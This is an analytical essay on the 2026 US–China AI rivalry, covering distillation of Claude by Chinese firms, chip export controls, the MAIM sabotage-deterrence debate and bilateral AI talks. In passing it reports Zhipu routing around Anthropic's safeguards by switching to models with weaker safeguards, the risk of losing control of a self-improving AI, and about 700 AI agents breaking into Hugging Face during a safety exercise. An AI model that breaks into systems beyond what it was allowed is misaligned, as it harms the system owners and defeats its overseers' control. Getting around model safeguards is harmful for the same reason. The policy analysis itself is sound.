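A rival can learn a great deal from a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a company asks a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The quality of the copy depends partly on how many answers the copier collects and how much compute it has for training, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading American AI companies set up.

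Better security around the weights does not prevent distillation, because a company that sells access to a model has to give out the model's answers. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. A company can therefore protect its best model by not selling it widely, but it then loses income that could pay for the next one.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger figures. The last column below gives the daily average for each total.

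| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

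Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, enough to match the whole February total in less than a week. Outsiders can't check these figures, and Anthropic competes with the companies it names. But Anthropic has its own server records, and it says it identified each company with high confidence.

The copying also sent sensitive data to an American company. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the answers for training. The requests included working passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage from a user Anthropic thinks was linked to the Chinese army.

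### The American advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

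The advisory's dates are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and the middle of 2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out after that. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, after the period the advisory gives. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, and the last V3 updates came late enough to have used every model on the list. The agencies may have meant these updates, but they do not say so. The list is therefore no evidence that the original R1, which alarmed investors in January 2025, was trained using the newer American models.

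The advisory also says Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top public model at the time, to train its Kimi K3. Anthropic's report, published two days later, says Moonshot's campaign mainly targeted the less advanced Opus models. It mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, apparently Zhipu's attempt to copy the model's hacking skills, which Zhipu abandoned because of Anthropic's safeguards. The agencies may have had other evidence that they did not publish.

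China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September that the accusations had no basis in evidence or law. According to The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that the whole industry uses, and accused Washington of a double standard because American developers have distilled Chinese models. The Associated Press's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

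The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, but that does not rebut the charge that Chinese companies used fraud to get access. American companies can learn from most of the best Chinese models without false accounts, because those models are free to download. The American agencies overstate their case when they call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' work. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half of the gap between American and Chinese models. A company that would be about a year behind without distillation must be doing much of its own work.

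### Defences against distillation

The agencies advised American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. Besides spoiling training runs, altered answers could slow a rival by making it distrust everything it collects. The Soviet bomb project was slower to use stolen designs because it feared they were false, and the agencies say Chinese companies already test the answers they collect for tampering.

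Cooperation between companies matters because a distiller can switch suppliers. After giving up on Fable, Zhipu's staff turned to another American company's leading model and used an older Claude model to grade that model's answers, because they thought both had weaker safeguards. Nuclear exporters had the same problem and agreed not to make sales that another exporter in their group had refused.

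In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said that early evidence showed new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. The campaigns in the table add up to about 190 million exchanges. Cuts of that size would have left between 1.9 million and 19 million, and the higher figure exceeds the total that alarmed the company in February. Anthropic's research also found that distillation can help a copier significantly with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. The new defences could therefore make copying much harder without ending it, and distillers will look for ways round them.

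### Chip controls and the ways round them

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to the uranium that Groves tried to corner, and their supply is about as concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Since December 2024, American rules have also barred sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. Only about 16 per cent of the AI chips made in 2026 by Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese memory. The rest used stockpiled or smuggled memory, or slower substitutes.

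Chip controls have some advantages over the uranium monopoly. Soviet prospectors could find new ore, while China has to develop lithography machines that took ASML decades to perfect. The Soviet Union needed only enough plutonium for one bomb to end the American monopoly, but an AI company needs more compute every year to stay competitive, so a shortage continues to hold it back.

As of late 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China but has only about 16 times as much available, because China also uses American chips. By the end of 2027, those chips will supply about two thirds of China's AI computing power. Without them, a 16-fold gap would grow to 48-fold.

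Some of these chips reach China legally. In January 2026 the United States approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but Beijing told its companies to hold off to protect Chinese chipmakers. Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the American limits. These cards are meant for gaming and design but can also run AI. Khan's buyers used a similar gap in the nuclear export lists.

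Smuggling is harder to measure. In one case, smugglers put a made-up brand on Nvidia chips, and their network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth, which is a few thousand chips at tens of thousands of dollars each. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that restricted B300 chips were also found in a data centre used by China Telecom. Pressure on transit countries can help. After Washington threatened to restrict Malaysia's chip supply, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 per cent, though some of that trade may have moved elsewhere.

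Chinese companies get most of their foreign computing power by renting chips in other countries. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding their training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there with Nvidia chips that export controls had kept out of China. They planned to train a model on the servers and fly home with it, which the controls could not prevent.

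### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict such rentals. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies based in China, or a few other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* estimates that the limit equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Servers like those in Malaysia usually hold eight chips, so the four engineers had probably rented about 2,400, well over the limit even if the chips were an older type.

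Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Companies that already rent out more than the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and the rule covers anyone who uses rented chips to train models for Chinese companies (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

The rule depends on data centres finding out who their customers are. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A Chinese company could also rent through a foreign front, much as Khan's suppliers shipped parts through Dubai. But a large training run needs thousands of chips working together for weeks,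 which is harder to hide than a shipment of centrifuge parts.

The rule may also be open to legal challenge. The Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the supplier sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had asked Congress to extend its powers, apparently because it thought a new law was necessary. The House passed such a bill in January 2026, but it had not become law.

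The US government has meanwhile dropped its export control on the weights of advanced AI models. A January 2025 rule had introduced the control, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes. Requiring an export licence would not have prevented theft. The Trump administration announced that spring that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally withdrew it.

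China objects to the new limits. Its foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", and its commerce ministry said on 1 December that the limits were meant to suppress Chinese AI, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*.

### How much lead perfect secrecy could add

Researchers estimate that China should be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, but it is six and a half months behind. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation has helped China as much as having four times as many chips would.

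These figures fit a simple rule, in which the lag grows by the same amount each time the compute gap doubles. A 16-fold gap is four doublings. If it causes a lag of 13 months, each doubling costs China 3.25 months, so for a compute gap *g* the lag in months is

3.25 × log₂(*g*).

If distillation is worth four times as many chips, it reduces the effective chip gap from 16-fold to fourfold, which implies a lead of 6.5 months. The same rule gives a rough estimate of what tighter controls could achieve.

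| | Effective compute gap | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026, with distillation and American chips | 4 | 6.5 months |
| No distillation | 16 | 13 months |
| No American chips | 12.5 | 12 months |
| Neither | 50 | 18 months |

Perfect secrecy would therefore add about six and a half months to the American lead, assuming that distillation is the only important leak now. A complete cutoff of chips would add slightly less, and only after several years, because the chips China already has will keep working. The inputs are all rough and come from one source, so the table shows only the likely scale of the gains. It also assumes that nobody steals the weights of the best American model. Such a theft could cut the lead to almost nothing until the Americans finished their next model.

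By these figures, copying has halved the lead the United States could have had in AI. Soviet spying shortened the nuclear monopoly by a smaller share, but by much more time, according to Holloway's dates.

Secrecy can do even less once someone publishes a capable model. Most of China's best models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights. The best open-weight model is therefore at most roughly six and a half months behind the American leaders, about the same as the best Chinese model. Russia or Iran can use it without spying, provided they have the chips to run it.

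Stopping distillation would probably slow these free models too, because Chinese companies make so many of them. But American companies also publish weights. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-oss-20b in 2025, and the September advisory lists it among the models that Moonshot distilled. If one American company published a model nine months behind the leaders, China could download it and would be at most about nine months behind, even if every other company kept its secrets perfectly.

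## Threatening rival AI projects, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, called for an international agreement to halt the development of advanced AI. He wrote in Time magazine that the agreement's members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside it broke the ban. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the research institute he co-founded, quotes the line and explains that it assumes other countries would see dangerous progress coming and that an attack would stop it.

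Yudkowsky's proposed ban would also have covered the countries enforcing it, so it was not a way for anyone to keep a monopoly. His proposal is closest to the Baruch Plan of 1946, which backed international control with penalties. But the United States already had atomic bombs in 1946 and would have kept them until the controls worked, whereas nobody yet had the kind of AI that Yudkowsky wanted to ban.

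### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that governments would make such threats even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the American research group Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect that if a country tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that once every government understands this, none should try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

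"Superintelligence Strategy" warns about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. It argues that a country would most likely reach superintelligence through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. It gives the example of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person and is copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies together made research only ten times faster, they would make a decade of progress in a year.

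At that speed, a short lead would matter a great deal. China's best models are about six and a half months behind America's. If a Chinese company started a recursion that much later than an American one, the American company would already have made 65 months' worth of progress at the old pace, compared with the less than 50 months that the whole nuclear monopoly lasted.

Rivals would have two reasons to stop the leading country's AI project. The country might use its AI to dominate them, or it might lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Because of the second risk, even a government that trusted the leader's intentions might want to stop the project.

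Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe attacks. The last column of the table adds a comparable act against a nuclear programme.

| Step | What a rival might do to an AI project | Nuclear comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Read developers' messages and break into their phones | U-2 flights over China |
| Covert sabotage | Steal weights, spoil training runs, make chips fail more often | Stuxnet |
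| Open cyberattack | Delete code, disable a data centre or its power plant | The explosion that cut the power at Natanz in 2021 |
| Physical attack | Strike data centres or power plants | The raid on Osirak |
| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres, or threaten targets unrelated to AI | The war with Iran in 2026 |

To keep the standoff stable, governments would have to leave their AI projects exposed by agreeing not to fortify large data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Burying a data centre would be difficult anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and cost several hundred billion dollars.

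Governments would also build data centres far from cities, tell each other how they would respond to particular acts, and improve their cyberattacks so that they would not need missiles. Inspectors would help them distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs a chatbot. AI systems might one day inspect sites and report only whether they were following the rules, which would protect the sites' other secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep advanced chips from terrorists and small hostile states, whom threats might not deter.

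### Threatening the leader

Unlike the threats proposed in the 1940s to keep a monopoly, MAIM is meant to prevent one. A comparable threat would have been the Soviet Union warning in 1944 that it would destroy Oak Ridge unless the Americans stopped work on the bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a congressional advisory commission's suggestion of an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. They expect that satellites would spot the site and that China would not wait for the project to succeed.

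But the leading country could use the same escalation ladder. If the United States sabotaged every Chinese project that came close to its own, it would be following something like the rule General Groves proposed in 1946. MAIM prevents a monopoly only if the stronger side also leaves its own projects vulnerable to sabotage.

Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI powers. As precedents they cite Bertrand Russell's proposals for preventive war and the American plans to attack China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. These show that people consider such attacks when they fear a rival's growth, but the United States carried out neither. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. MIRI asks why governments are not already threatening or sabotaging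 each other's AI projects if the prediction is right. Neither side cites a case in which one state wrecked another's training run, so both argue mostly from nuclear history and war games.

### Seeing a rival's progress

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, doubts that either the United States or China could reliably tell when the other was close to superintelligence. He argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres may be poor guides to progress, because better algorithms or more efficient use of data could matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 partly for that reason. A rival would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories that are developing leading models. A government that feared sabotage would also have good reason to spread false information about its progress.

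A government could therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. The second mistake is easy to make even with good intelligence, because real bids would be rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one large AI project in twenty is a real bid, and that intelligence officers flag 80 per cent of real bids and 10 per cent of harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 40 real bids and 95 harmless projects. If a government attacked every flagged project, about seven in ten of its targets would be harmless. If the officers flagged only 1 per cent of harmless projects, about one target in five would still be harmless.

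Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections they recommend would improve visibility. They are right that MAIM did not create the problem, but poor visibility weakens MAIM more than it would other strategies, because MAIM relies on governments attacking the right project at the right time.

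MAIM also conflicts with efforts to prevent model theft. Hendrycks and Khoja cite lax security at the laboratories as one reason rivals could sabotage them. If American companies kept Chinese spies out, China would also lose its best way of learning that an American project was harmless. Security that stopped criminals but not the best intelligence services would suit MAIM, but a company that knows the value of its model weights is unlikely to want it.

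### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks has given as an example of a red line a recursion in which thousands of AIs do fully automated research. MIRI thinks this is about as late as anyone could react. By then, little would separate ordinary automated programming from a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. AI systems are also taking over research gradually, so there may be no day on which a rival clearly crosses the line. Even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and they can often improve a model considerably after training it.

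MIRI also finds the plan circular. Threats are supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspections, but a government may need inspections to know when to carry out its threats.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have suggested they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. If a rival misjudges the line, others can warn it with a mild act of sabotage before anyone does worse.

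If AI research were going ten times as fast as before, a government that took three months to notice, argue and act would let its rival make two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Vague red lines also have limits, since fear of an attack did not stop Iran from raising its uranium enrichment to 60 per cent in steps.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at factories that make advanced chips or data centres that gather large amounts of compute. Outsiders could see these more easily than a change in how a laboratory does its research. But the rule would forbid much of what American and Chinese companies are now building, and it would delay the benefits of advanced AI along with the dangers.

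### How much delay sabotage would buy

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would work well enough. The owner of a wrecked data centre could rebuild it or move the training elsewhere, and companies may learn to spread one training run across many sites. MIRI adds that developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they could notice interference and go back to an earlier saved copy. It cites an estimate that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the work but never stopped it.

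Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A country that fears sabotage has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it fortifies its data centres and refuses to talk, other governments learn something about its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years.

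Delaying an AI project is probably more useful than delaying a nuclear one was. Bombing Iran's centrifuges only postponed the bomb, but sabotage that delayed the leading American company by six and a half months would let its closest Chinese rivals catch up. This would prevent a monopoly, although both countries might still build superintelligence. But if the Americans did equal damage in return, the gap would stay the same.

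Deterring a country from trying at all is harder. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND that a country loses about as much by halting its own project as by having it sabotaged. A country may therefore decide to proceed and risk sabotage. Under Debs and Monteiro's condition for deterring a weapons programme, sabotage has to succeed at least 90 per cent of the time if a successful project is worth ten times its cost, and at least 99 per cent of the time if it is worth 100 times its cost.

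Hendrycks and colleagues say that the winner might gain control of the world, so by their own account sabotage would have to be almost perfect to deter anyone. MIRI concludes that the threat would need to include punishment beyond the AI project, which is the most dangerous step on the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja still doubt that any state would continue regardless if it expected so strong a response. That may be true of cautious leaders, but MIRI notes that leaders who fear a rival will get there first could accept risks they would normally refuse.

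### Escalation

The RAND researchers also warned that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, and called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the real aggressor is the country seeking total dominance. General Orvil Anderson defended preventive war in almost the same way in the 1940s. In both cases the attacker has to judge how its rival intends to use a technology it hasn't finished building.

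According to Wildeford and Delaney, the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China could risk nuclear war with a cyberattack alone. They describe an alternative in which the United States would harden its data centres, hide its progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They admit that this would be risky, but argue that it would keep an American victory possible, whereas MAIM would rule one out.

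Arnold fears that exposed data centres could tempt both sides to attack first. If each government expects to be attacked as it gets close to superintelligence, waiting looks dangerous to both. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that states might act too early, but they blame the AI race itself. They think such mistakes would be less likely if states knew the ladder of escalating responses in advance.

Two of the RAND critics have since suggested making AI projects harder to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

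Both camps can claim Cold War precedents. The superpowers limited the defences of their cities, but they put missiles in hardened silos and submarines so that neither side would gain by shooting first. MAIM would leave data centres vulnerable, like the cities, while the RAND proposals would protect them, more like the missiles. Protecting them would reduce the temptation to strike first but do less to stop a country determined to win the race.

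### A target with nuclear weapons

The biggest difference from the American monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is that the likely target now has nuclear weapons. An American attack on the Soviet Union in 1948 could have led the Soviet army to seize Western Europe, but the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb to use against American cities. Today the United States and China can each respond to an attack on their data centres with nuclear weapons.

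The Soviet threat against China in 1969 is a closer comparison for MAIM than American action against Iran's nuclear programme, the example Hendrycks and Khoja use. China had only a few bombs, and the Soviet Union did not attack. Iran had no bomb to retaliate with, and the outside world lost most of its ability to monitor the programme because of the attacks.

Whether a strike on a rival's AI project seems worthwhile depends heavily on how much harm leaders expect from the project's success. Suppose they put the harm to their own country from a rival's superintelligence at 100, the harm from a strike at 10 in money and diplomatic damage, and the harm from a nuclear war at 2,000. The strike is worthwhile only if the risk that it leads to nuclear war is below 4.5 per cent. If they put the harm from the rival's success at 1,000, they will accept a risk of almost 50 per cent.

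These numbers are invented, but they show that MAIM depends on leaders being convinced that superintelligence threatens their country's survival. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that leaders would be sure enough to fire missiles at data centres in response to AI training, which is an ordinary business activity. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as officials come to understand the danger. They also point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks. That makes the lower steps of the ladder believable, but it is little evidence that a president would order a missile strike on a nuclear power.

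The risk also depends on where a data centre is. The war of 2026 damaged data centres in the Gulf, far from the United States and China. On 20 November President Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he enforces this, more American computing power will be in the United States, where an attack would be most likely to bring nuclear retaliation.

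### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

A large enough lead in AI might remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI could help a country find submarines, locate mobile missile launchers, deceive an enemy's commanders or build a working missile defence, but Wildeford and Delaney think nuclear powers could probably harden their forces enough to strike back.

Disarming a nuclear power is difficult because the attacker must destroy almost every weapon. If an attacker destroys each of *n* weapons with probability *p*, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is *p*ⁿ. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 300 warheads would leave three on average, and would have only a 5 per cent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90 per cent, it would need a 99.96 per cent chance of destroying each one.

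The formula is misleading if many weapons can fail for the same reason. A cyberattack that shut down a country's whole command system could disable hundreds of missiles at once. An AI that found a flaw allowing such an attack would be more dangerous than one that was only better at finding submarines. The attacker still could not rehearse the full operation, and would risk losing its own cities to retaliation if it failed.

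Another reason to doubt that AI would undo nuclear deterrence is the time it takes to manufacture sensors and interceptors and put them in place. A rival that saw them coming could build more warheads or decoys. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that a state with superintelligence could develop and field new weapons much faster than anyone else, but it would still need factories to produce them. A lead of a few months therefore seems unlikely to undo deterrence unless AI finds a flaw that disables many weapons at once, though a lead equivalent to many years of progress might.

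If China's nuclear deterrent is safe, it has less to fear from an American lead and little reason to risk attacking American data centres. If the deterrent is in danger, China would have to act while its missiles still worked, because those missiles would make the United States hesitate to retaliate.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push governments towards inspections and enforceable agreements. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, within their regular trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American name for the talks is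 the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

The US-China talks on AI made slow progress at first. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that officials had talked at a technical level but that "we don't have anything to announce", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sounded more hopeful in a speech that the Russian state agency Sputnik covered in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, and he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

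Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ.

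None of these announcements lets either government inspect the other's AI projects or specifies what would provoke an attack, and MAIM needs these most. The incident channel could still keep an accident from being mistaken for sabotage. In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If agents broke into a Chinese network in a similar way, the United States could explain the accident before China took it for an attack.

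Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that current relations would allow. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

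The United States kept trying to slow China down throughout the talks. It issued its limits on renting advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The presidents parted without settling the dispute over chips and planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
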